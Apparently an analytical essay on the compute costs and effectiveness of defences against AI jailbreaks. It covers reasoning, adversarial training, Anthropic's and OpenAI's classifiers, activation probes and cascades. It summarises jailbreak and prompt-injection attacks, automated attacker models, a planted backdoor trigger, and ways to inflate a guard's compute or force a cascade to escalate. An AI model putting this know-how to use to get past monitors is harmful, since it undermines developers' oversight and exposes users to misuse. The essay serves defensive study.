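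Many requests are easy to judge, so an early decision isn't necessarily a bad one. It is more worrying that switching reasoning on or off left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and that no model improved on both harmful and harmless ones. With reasoning on, three models tended to comply more with both kinds, and the fourth tended to refuse more of both. Ri and colleagues didn't measure how long an attacker would have to search, so their results give no exact elasticity. But if the last four-fifths of the reasoning rarely change the decision, the elasticity over that range must be close to zero.

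Reasoning seems to help more when the harm is hard to see. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on harmful requests placed in long documents. The models responded safely about 95% of the time when the request was stated in full, but only 40–46% of the time when they had to infer it from information scattered through the document. More reasoning improved refusals, partly because the models recognised the harmful purpose more often, but some unsafe answers remained. The test doesn't include an attacker who searches for longer as the defence improves, so it can't be used to estimate an elasticity either.

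Results differed greatly between developers. With documents of about 16,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 responded safely to 67% to 75% of the scattered requests, and Gemini 3 Pro to 10% to 20%. Both are reasoning models, so most of this gap must come from something other than the ability to reason, probably their training.

What the model reasons about also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) measured an internal signal of refusal in Qwen3-14B after the model had reasoned about an unrelated puzzle. For harmful requests, the signal weakened as this reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. According to Fortune (2025), the attack succeeded 27% of the time with minimal reasoning, 51% with reasoning of natural length and at least 80% with extended reasoning. The attacker, not the developer, chose how the model spent the extra compute.

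Results for Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that separate safeguards can matter far more than reasoning. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's May 2026 system card on prompt injection against the model's browser agent. With reasoning on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and reasoning off, none succeeded in any of 129 test environments. The difference between 0.5% and zero is small, but it doesn't suggest that reasoning provided the protection.

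### Attackers who use reasoning models

Attackers can use extra reasoning too, and they spend compute on it only while searching for a jailbreak. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models written instructions and let them attack nine other models in conversation, with no further human help. They report success on 97.14% of 70 harmful requests across all combinations of attacker and target. That equals 68 of the 70 requests, so the figure probably counts a request as successful if any combination worked, in which case a single attacker facing a single target would succeed less often.

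Even so, this changes the attacker's costs. The earlier estimate for a biological jailbreak was $500 of skilled labour. If a reasoning model can do the same work, the attacker pays for tokens instead and needs less skill. The developer's spending on D does not prevent this fall in K.

Attackers also get diminishing returns from more reasoning and search. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write attacks on OpenAI's o4-mini and score the answers. The attack succeeded on 21.2% of 400 harmful requests with one candidate prompt at each step, 24.9% with four, and 26.1% with eight. A search that combined several strategies reached 33.7%, but it had to test many more than eight candidates.

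If every search ran to its full length, the attack with eight candidates would use as much compute per success as about 31 one-candidate searches on a single request, compared with 4.7 for the attack with one candidate. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer does better to give up on a difficult request and try another. A wider search makes sense only for an attacker who needs one particular answer.

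*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar pattern on much stronger targets. One automated attack refined its prompts in steps, and 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step. By the third step, further refinement added little. Against the newer Fable 5.1, the most effective attack in the study also used the least compute and involved no refinement. Diminishing returns therefore don't protect a developer much, because many attacks succeed before returns diminish.

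### Robust models gain more from extra compute

Zaremba and colleagues also tested attacks on images, where extra reasoning helped much less. Images altered to fool another model misled a version of o1 about 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. Their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) is that extra compute helps more when the attacked input resembles what the model saw in training. They argue that if an attack makes the input too unfamiliar, the model can't follow its instructions well enough to benefit from reasoning about them.

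They tested this on three related models that answer questions about images. LLaVA had no training against attacks, FARE had a little and Delta2 had a lot. An attacker with access to the weights altered an image step by step to force a wrong answer, such as calling a football a cube. McDonald and colleagues added an instruction to trust a written description over the image, and repeated the description up to five times as a crude way of adding compute. These are the average numbers of steps the attacker needed:

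| Model and size of image changes | No instruction | Description once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, large changes | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE, large changes | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2, large changes | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| FARE, small changes | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |

The extra text added about 38 steps for Delta2 but only one or two for LLaVA. FARE benefited noticeably only when the changes were small, and therefore closer to those it was trained on. Both results fit the hypothesis.

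For Delta2, though, most of the gain came from adding the instruction, which doubled the number of steps. That change has no elasticity because the defence's compute started at zero. Giving the description five times instead of once raised the number of steps by another 24%, an elasticity of about 0.14. The elasticity is 0.06 for FARE with small changes and about 0.02 for LLaVA. So training increased the return on extra compute, but even the best return was low, and the averages are uncertain enough that some of Delta2's 24% rise could be chance.

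A second test used ordinary step-by-step reasoning on 200 altered images. Accuracy rose from 38% to 44.5% for LLaVA, from 56% to 65.5% for FARE and from 62% to 73% for Delta2. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the last two gains were statistically significant at the 1% level. That doesn't establish that the gains differ, since the largest and smallest are only nine images apart. Two much larger models without robustness training gained 0.5 and 5 points. A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained significantly from thousands of reasoning tokens only after the researchers had made its image-processing component more robust.

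RICH and OpenAI's explanation imply different remedies. If extra reasoning fails because the rules are vague, a developer should write clearer rules. If it fails because the attack is unfamiliar, the developer should train the model on similar attacks first. Both problems probably occur. The RICH experiments use altered images, where the correct answer is clear, so they can't show whether training would also help with requests people disagree about.

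### The return on training compute

Adversarial training increases the compute an attacker needs without using extra compute at query time. In Howe and colleagues' spam task, the elasticities were all below 1, but they appear only as slopes on a chart, without exact figures. One attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training that used just a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute still cut that attack's success rate to under 10%.

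The trend across sizes was more favourable to the defender, since larger models took more compute to attack. As an invented example, suppose the elasticity is 0.8 at every size, and a model ten times as large takes three times as much compute to attack. A developer who makes both the model and its adversarial training ten times as large multiplies the attacker's compute by 3 × 10^0.8, or about 19. The elasticity is therefore 1.28 when both grow together, compared with 0.8 for a model of fixed size.

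If the trend continued indefinitely, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. That would put the defender in a very strong position, because Howe and colleagues compare the attacker's compute for a single input with the defender's for the whole adversarial training run. But they leave out the compute for pretraining the larger model and serving it to every customer. As with reasoning, that compute counts as part of the defence unless the developer wanted the larger model anyway. The adversarially trained models in the study also had at most 12 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

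*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, an October 2026 reanalysis of the same data, estimates how the defender's compute grows with model size. Its author, Jeremy Canale, registered the method before examining the results. For spam models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the adversarial training compute needed to bring attack success down to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much compute. The requirement fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The estimated exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49.

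The exponent of 0.60 may be too low, which would make large models look easier to defend than they are. Howe and colleagues trained the smaller models for more rounds, which probably inflated those models' compute figures. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but they provide too little data to settle the question, since the interval for the exponent among them runs from −0.37 to 0.87.

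Every model faced a 128-step attack, so the exponent isn't an elasticity of attack compute. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, so one could say that the attacker's compute grew as N while the defender's grew as N^0.60, for an elasticity of about 1.7. But the developer also runs the larger model on every query it serves, and that compute grows as N too.

How little compute adversarial training uses to begin with may matter more to a developer than either number. If it uses 0.03% of pretraining compute, the developer can do 100 times as much and still use only 3%. At an assumed elasticity of 0.8, that would multiply the compute an attack needs by about 40, and the developer would do the training only once. Increasing reasoning 100-fold, from 150 tokens per query to 15,000, would multiply the example service's daily compute by ten. At the elasticity of 0.19 estimated for QwQ, it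 would multiply the compute an attack needs by only 2.4.

That comparison assumes the attacker uses the kind of attack the developer trained against. Howe and colleagues trained their models on attack text at the end of the prompt. When they moved the text to the beginning, models of every size lost most of their robustness. Against new attacks or positions, the elasticity was even lower.

Canale found a similar dependence in a pilot study on a different problem. He planted a hidden behaviour, set off by a secret trigger in the prompt, in Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. Training removed the behaviour within 128 to 256 examples when the defender knew the trigger, but the behaviour remained at four of the five model sizes when the defender didn't.

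## Checker models and cascades

Developers train checker models in advance, but running them on every query takes further compute. According to Anthropic's figures, its first checkers added 23.7% to the compute for serving Claude in early 2025, and a version from January 2026 adds about 1%. The newer version also seems at least as hard to get past.

### What a checker reads

An input classifier reads the prompt and can block it before the main model generates anything. But many jailbreak prompts look harmless. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, found that Llama Guard 2, an open checker model from Meta, detected only 71.6% of one automated attack's prompts when given only the prompts. An output classifier reads the answer instead, so the developer has already used compute to generate at least part of the answer before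 the classifier can block it. It can also miss an answer written in a code that only the prompt explains. Exchange classifiers miss fewer of these answers because they read the prompt and answer together.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for what a checker costs if it is itself a language model:

cost = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written × samples)

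Samples are the number of times the checker repeats its judgement so that the service can average the scores. A classifier that returns only a score writes almost nothing, so it uses nearly all of its compute to read. A checker that reasons in words also uses compute for every word it writes, and taking five samples multiplies that compute by five.

The number of tokens a checker reads depends on how often it rereads the conversation from the start. For 20 messages of 500 tokens each, a checker that reads each message once reads 10,000 tokens, but one that rereads everything after each new message reads 105,000. An exchange classifier needs the earlier messages as context, so Cunningham and colleagues store and reuse the computation for text it has already read.

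### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The first system paired an input classifier with an output classifier. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits content about the properties of household chemicals and forbids content about purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote prompts and answers of each kind, and the team translated and reworded them and put some into the form of known jailbreaks. They fine-tuned language models on the results to make the classifiers. To cover a new kind of harm, a developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

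The two classifiers also protect each other. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a secret code with the model, because the output classifier might not detect harmful content in a coded answer.

Sharma and colleagues reported on two systems. The fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, the 23.7% overhead and the 0.38-point rise in refusals all come from automated tests of the second. The bounty programme tested an earlier prototype, whose classifiers were as large as the model they guarded and blocked about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) attacking it and submitted 113 reports. Nine contained answers to more than six of the ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model, and none answered all ten. The prototype resisted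 attack impressively, but it refused too much ordinary traffic to be sold as a service.

The defence did less well in a week-long public demonstration in February 2025. According to Anthropic's announcement, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of Claude guarded by classifiers. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week, though it could have done so on a live service.

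Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the bounty programme to see what each classifier contributed. With only Claude's safety training in place, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, a factor of seven, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%, a further factor of four. The starting rate was low, probably because participants had often softened the questions to get them past the classifiers.

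More compute did help when the design stayed the same. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on identical data, and the larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false refusals. More training data also helped, and it adds to the fixed compute, F, but not to the compute per query. A full-size Claude instructed to act as the checker used more compute per query than the fine-tuned classifiers and stopped fewer jailbreaks.

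### What a cascade costs

The cost of a cascade depends heavily on its escalation rate, e, the share of exchanges that the first stage passes to the second. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange and the second costs c₂, the average cost is

C = c₁ + e·c₂

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade whose first stage used about a third as much compute per input as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the cascade uses 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the total, which matches the share the paper reports.

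| First stage | c₁ | Escalated | Total, as a share of c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Model a third the size | 0.333 | 10% | 43% |
| Model a third the size | 0.333 | 5% | 38% |
| Almost free | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Almost free | 0 | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Halving the escalation rate cuts a cascade's total compute by only about 12% when the smaller model is the first stage, but by about half when the first stage uses almost no compute. An attacker who deliberately triggers escalation therefore increases the total by a larger proportion in the second case.

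A cascade misses some jailbreaks that one stage alone would catch, because both stages have to flag them. If the first stage escalates 98% of jailbreaks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. Developers can compensate by setting a low threshold for escalation, since a false alarm at the first stage uses some compute but doesn't cause a refusal. Anthropic's latest system escalates 5.5% of traffic and refuses 0.05%, so the second stage clears about 99 of every 100 exchanges it checks. For the example service with 100 million queries a day, that means 50,000 refusals a day, compared with 5.5 million if the first stage refused everything it flagged.

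### Activation probes

The almost-free first stage is a probe, which reuses the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce for each token. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer's only extra computation is the multiplication and addition.

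Cunningham and colleagues calculate the compute needed to check a model with 27 billion parameters, 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 FLOPs per token. A separate checker with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The model itself uses about 54 billion FLOPs per token, so the probe adds 0.0007% and the separate checker about 15%.

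Training a probe to work during generation is hard because it has to judge an answer before the model has finished writing it. The training labels describe whole exchanges, and many harmful answers begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't trigger it. They also weight the training towards the tokens the probe scores as most likely harmful, so it isn't penalised for treating a harmless opening as harmless. The resulting probe missed about 1.4% of recorded jailbreak attempts, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model.

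The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes. Averaging their scores worked better than averaging the scores of two separate classifiers, even though the two classifiers used about a third more compute. Lohn's layers multiply the attacker's work only if they fail on different attacks, and a probe seems to do this better than a second classifier trained on the same examples.

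Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service, while a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as that checker. On their overall measure of error, the probe they selected came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as the checker. The overall measure conceals some large differences:

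| Type of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain requests for attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests newly disguised by another model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks but missed twice as many of the newly disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. By contrast, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final answer. The two results don't directly conflict, because Google's probes read only prompts and Anthropic's also follow the answer. But a developer who used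 a probe alone would be relying on it against new and adaptive attacks, where the evidence that probes work is weakest.

Cascades recover some of the loss. Google's version accepts a prompt if the probe's score is very low, rejects it if the score is very high, and sends the rest to Flash. It made the fewest errors when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, though the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues also report beating Flash with roughly a fiftieth of its compute. The cascade formula implies that sending 8% of prompts to Flash should take about a twelfth of the compute of sending them all, so the two figures probably describe different settings, unless the escalated prompts were unusually short.

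Better probe design also reduced the compute needed for training. Older types of probe, trained on short prompts, missed 88% to 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Training on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe, which searches for the most suspicious short stretch of text, missed only 3% of these attacks after training on short prompts alone.

### Four systems compared

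Cunningham and colleagues tested four successive Anthropic systems by offering people rewards to break them. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered at least six of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Compute is relative to the first system:

| System | Compute | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
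|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute because a larger model read the answers. The cascade formula implies that the second stage alone would score about 64 on this scale (27.8/0.433), compared with 150 for the exchange classifier it replaced. Newer models and more efficient software account for this reduction, which the paper puts at a factor of three, though that doesn't quite fit its other figures. Adding a first stage that uses less compute lowered the total to 27.8. Replacing that stage with a probe and escalating 5.5% of traffic gives 0.055 × 64, or 3.5.

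At 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead, the checks add 0.8% to serving costs. Anthropic gives roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage depends on which model the checkers guard. If a smaller model cost a fifth as much to serve, the same checks would add about 5% to its serving costs.

The evidence that later systems used less compute is much stronger than the evidence that they were harder to break. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, a gap at least as favourable to the last one as the observed gap would appear about 15% of the time. The order of the last three systems could easily be due to chance. Together, those three had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first system, and a gap that large would appear by chance a little under 5% of the time. So the later designs were probably harder to break than the first,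 and very unlikely to be many times easier to break.

Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria, raised the top reward to $35,000, and cut the rewards for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions. The extra information should have made these systems easier to break, while the lower rewards may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes.

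The results also depend on who is attacking. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that made the two-stage cascade answer all eight questions about as fully as an unguarded model would. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Participants found none for the latest system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but researchers have since built an automated attack that works on Anthropic's classifiers from late 2025.

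Even with these doubts, the comparison shows that compute is a poor measure of a defence's strength. Between the first and last systems, Anthropic's compute fell by a factor of 29 while the number of queries per vulnerability rose from about 53,000 to 198,000. This gives an elasticity of queries per vulnerability with respect to compute of −0.4. But elasticity describes the effect of adding compute to the same design, and here the design changed, so the negative figure does not show that removing compute strengthens a defence. The switch to an exchange classifier is closer to a case of using more compute to get more protection. Compute rose by half and the vulnerability rate roughly halved, for an elasticity of about 1.8, although two vulnerabilities are far too few to rely on.

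### What other developers spend

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for subjects such as biology and self-harm. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that pick out conversations on sensitive subjects and a larger model, Safety Reasoner, that checks them against written policies. OpenAI's first stage looks for a topic, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter should be harder to fool, since a jailbreak about pathogens usually still involves biology, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as those about biology homework, to the second stage.

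In some launches, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of OpenAI's total compute. If that total includes the safety reasoning, the overhead on everything else is 16/84, or about 19%. This covers much more than jailbreaks, including step-by-step checks on generated images and video. OpenAI tends to launch models with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjust both as it learns about the risks. Safety Reasoner's main advantage is that OpenAI can change a policy without retraining anything. Ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform Safety Reasoner's open version, with less compute per query.

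OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a higher overhead, roughly 20% of the compute monitored, for a new system with a different purpose. The system watches OpenAI's own models during training and testing for unauthorised actions, such as breaking into other computers. Like Anthropic's, it begins with probes on every token, but its later stages are automated investigators that study a model's actions and reasoning at length. A first stage that uses almost no compute therefore doesn't guarantee a low total overhead. By the cascade formula, the overhead would be 20% if OpenAI escalated 2% of the work and each investigation took ten times as much compute as the work it examined.

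According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI told reporters that this cost comes from internal research, so it wouldn't pass it on to customers. OpenAI has since added similar monitoring whenever customers use its GPT-6 Astra model with tools. It says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no percentage.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company added probes for cyberattacks with GPT-5.6 to counter misuse by customers. With Astra, it put more effort into training the main model to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Figures for checker overhead wouldn't reflect such an improvement.

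### Cheaper guard models

Several research groups have tried to keep the accuracy of checkers that reason in words without the compute needed to write out the reasoning. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, started with a checker that writes an argument that a prompt is harmless, then an argument that it is harmful, and then compares the two. They trained a new version to do the equivalent work in 32 special tokens that it processes all at once. The new version had similar accuracy and ran 19.4 times as fast on single prompts and 10.9 times as fast on batches of 50.

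*RealGuard* (2026) reports similar results with a different design. Its checkers take 27 to 57 milliseconds per decision, depending on their size, and run about 13 to 16 times as fast as a checker that writes out its reasoning. The same tests show how much time even a little writing adds. Llama Guard 3 wrote about three tokens per decision and took 29 milliseconds, while Roblox Guard wrote 54 and took 244 milliseconds but was considerably more accurate.

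Cai and colleagues had several very small models write quick draft answers, then gave these to an input classifier along with the prompt before the main model started. The drafts can help because a jailbreak that works on the main model will often work on at least one small model too. On average, this method missed fewer jailbreaks than checking either the prompt alone or the main model's answer, but the improvement varied so widely between attacks and models that a developer couldn't rely on it.

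Cai and colleagues also report a 97% cut in response time for jailbreaks compared with checking the real answer, because the service can block them before generating a full answer. Harmless prompts took 0.59% longer. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the method would save a developer very little compute overall.

Speed can also be a misleading guide to cost. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) ran a version of Llama Guard alongside a main model and found that it added no delay, because it always finished before the main model had written its 200-token answer. But it occupied a second graphics processor and about 140 gigabytes of memory, so the developer would have to buy another chip. Most of this work tests checkers on fixed sets of prompts, so it provides little evidence of how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that gets through.

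### The price of refusing the wrong people

As the compute bill shrinks, false refusals make up more of a checker's cost. On the service with 100 million queries a day, the first Constitutional Classifiers would add $237,000 of compute a day and, if the 0.38-point rise was real, 380,000 refusals. The two costs would be equal if each refusal lost the developer 62 cents. The latest system would add about $10,000 of compute and at most 50,000 false refusals, since the 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals. With 50,000 false refusals, the costs would be equal at 20 cents each. If each cost a dollar in lost business, false refusals could account for $50,000 of a $60,000 daily bill.

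Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. The earlier figure came from a sample too small to distinguish from no change, however, and Anthropic's later version of the same design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that, the drop is about a third. The latest system also refuses more than the two-stage cascade did, which would mean about 14,000 extra refusals a day on the example service. In return, it would save about $58,000 in compute. The exchange is worth making unless each extra refusal costs more than about $4. (Anthropic measured the rates on different models' traffic, so the gap may not be exact.)

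The method that Cai and colleagues propose accepted 98% of harmless prompts, as did the checkers they compared it with. At that rate, the example service would refuse two million harmless prompts a day, 40 times as many as it would with Anthropic's latest system.

Averages also hide which users are refused most often. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for questions about chemistry, and Google's selected probe flagged 6.7% of legitimate security questions but 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. The people most affected are often those whose work the developer wants to support, such as a programmer checking a company's software for weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to security.

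Developers have to decide how many refusals of harmless prompts are as bad as one missed attack. When Kramár and colleagues set their probe's threshold, they gave the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. These weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so a single missed attack can still count for much more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as 1,000 false alarms. That ratio might be reasonable for a simple piece of malware, but it would be far too low for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

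### Paying people to break the system

Testing a checker takes human labour, which belongs in F. Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties for the 4,720 hours participants spent on its prototype, or about $20 an hour. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for a skilled attacker, the same work would have cost $472,000. Bounties are cheap because most participants win nothing, but good attackers may spend their time elsewhere for the same reason.

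At the same rate, the 1,736 hours that participants spent on the latest system would be worth about $174,000, which is about what the example service would spend on running the system for 17 days. A developer with that much traffic can easily afford it. A small company with a thousandth of the traffic would spend $10 a day on running the checker, so one such test would cost as much as running it for more than 47 years. The company would do better to buy a checker that someone else has tested. Anthropic also repeated the testing for each new design, because a classifier's record of resisting attack doesn't carry over to the next one.

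These tests also give a rough idea of K. The one participant who found a high-risk vulnerability in the latest system reported spending 30 hours on it, or $3,000 of labour. But the participants spent 1,736 hours in total for that one success, and an attacker can't know in advance whether they will be the one who succeeds. The expected cost for someone of average skill is therefore closer to $174,000 than to $3,000. Query fees add little, since 198,000 attempts at a cent each come to $1,980. Most of the attacker's cost is labour, which automated attacks reduce.

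## Attacks that run up the defender's bill

Some attackers want to make a service slow or costly to run rather than get a harmful answer from it, so the developer's bill, D, measures their success. The ratio of D to the attacker's bill matters little for ordinary jailbreaks, but here it shows how much damage the attacker does per dollar spent.

A defence that runs ten copies of every prompt does so whatever the prompt contains, so an attacker can increase the defender's compute only by sending more or longer prompts. A model that reasons longer about difficult questions uses less compute on ordinary traffic, and so does a cascade that passes only suspicious exchanges to a checker that needs more compute. But an attacker can write prompts that trigger the extra compute in both.

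### Inputs that prolong reasoning

*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces these attacks to "sponge examples", inputs that made earlier neural networks do unusually large amounts of computation. Some later versions for language models used gibberish to produce very long answers, but a perplexity filter easily catches it. Reasoning models are an easier target because they already vary how long they think. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research in which such models got stuck in loops when a question lacked a necessary premise, even without an attacker.

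Zaremba and colleagues used the term "nerd sniping" for cases where a model reasons far longer than a task of that difficulty usually takes, apparently without making progress. They suggested that attackers could cause this deliberately, and their automated attacker sometimes did, but they didn't measure how much compute it could waste.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, did measure it. They planted extra work in documents that a model reads to answer someone else's question. These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens for OpenAI's o1:

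| Task | Normal | Under attack | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current facts | 570 | 7,150 | 13 |
| Reading comprehension | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 |
| Object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 |
| Team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 |

The attack added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens in every test. The increase reached 46-fold on the reading questions mainly because they normally needed very little reasoning. The model's accuracy changed little, so a user would have had no obvious sign of the attack.

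The attack made GPT-5 use about 3,000 more tokens on a question about current facts, which comes to three cents at the $10 per million tokens that Kumar, Roh and colleagues list. They conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, partly because GPT-5 used more tokens under attack on these questions than the older o3-mini, but on the reading questions GPT-5 used fewer. The results give no sign that newer models reliably resist the attack, but they don't establish that newer models are more vulnerable either.

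Counting only reasoning tokens can understate how much compute an attack on a coding agent uses. A poisoned file increased Claude Code's reasoning tokens 2.8-fold, but its total tokens roughly quadrupled because it also wrote more output. The total rose almost as much for OpenAI's Codex, and more than tenfold for OpenCode running the open model Kimi K2.6.

Liu and colleagues studied attackers who send prompts directly. They trained a model to write short, natural-looking puzzles. Ten models generated an average of 18,759 tokens in response to these puzzles, compared with 11,926 for ordinary competition mathematics problems. An attacker could therefore elicit almost two-thirds as many tokens by copying problems from a public contest, and a developer would struggle to tell that attacker from a mathematics student.

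### Slowing down the guard

Checkers that reason in words have the same weakness. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked guards that write an analysis before each action an AI agent takes. They planted text in material the agent read, which made the analyses 13 to 63 times as long across eight models. In the worst case, from a test with several cooperating agents, one guard call took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal. The average slowdown for attacks through the same channel was eightfold.

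Zhou and colleagues could produce new versions of a poisoned file for a coding project at about seven cents each. They estimate that one such file could increase the guard's time on a single programming task from 138 seconds to 59 minutes. The file stays in the project, so it can affect every later session at no further cost to the attacker.

The planted text didn't make a guard fine-tuned to give short verdicts use much more compute. That happened only when Zhou and colleagues forced the guard to keep writing past its normal stopping point, which someone who controls only a web page probably couldn't do. Probes and classifiers that return a score should be safer still, since the content of a message can't make them run longer.

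An attacker can also make a guard block other users' harmless requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that inserting about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of harmless requests. The developer may save compute, because the service never answers the blocked requests, but loses the customers' business. The attacker has to get the characters into other people's prompts, for example through a malicious prompt template. This version of the attack also requires the guard's weights, which are public for Llama Guard.

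### Forcing a cascade to escalate

In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage cascade, an average exchange costs 0.43 times as much to check as running the second stage alone. If an attacker gets every one of their exchanges escalated, each costs 0.33 + 1 = 1.33, about three times the average. When attack traffic makes up a share s of the total, the average becomes

0.433 + 0.9·s

An attack share of 1% therefore raises checking compute by about 2%, and checking compute doubles only when the share reaches 48%. If the first stage is a probe that escalates 5.5% of ordinary traffic, the formula becomes 0.055 + 0.945·s, and checking compute doubles at a share of 5.8%.

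The probe cascade is still the cheaper one. For the example service with 100 million queries a day, Anthropic's figures imply that running the second stage on everything would cost about $152,000 a day. The daily checking bills would be:

| Attack share of traffic | Smaller model first | Probe first |
|---|---|---|
| None | $65,700 | $8,300 |
| 0.1% | $65,900 | $8,500 |
| 1% | $67,100 | $9,800 |
| 10% | $79,400 | $22,700 |

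At a 10% share, the attacker sends ten million queries a day. Answering them costs $100,000 and forced escalation adds only about $14,000, so the volume of hostile traffic is a bigger problem for the developer than the cascade.

Escalation matters more when the second stage is expensive. With the automated investigators in the earlier example, an attack share of 1% would raise the overhead from 20% to about 30%. If the attacker could also make each investigation triggered by the attack ten times as long, the overhead would reach about 120%.

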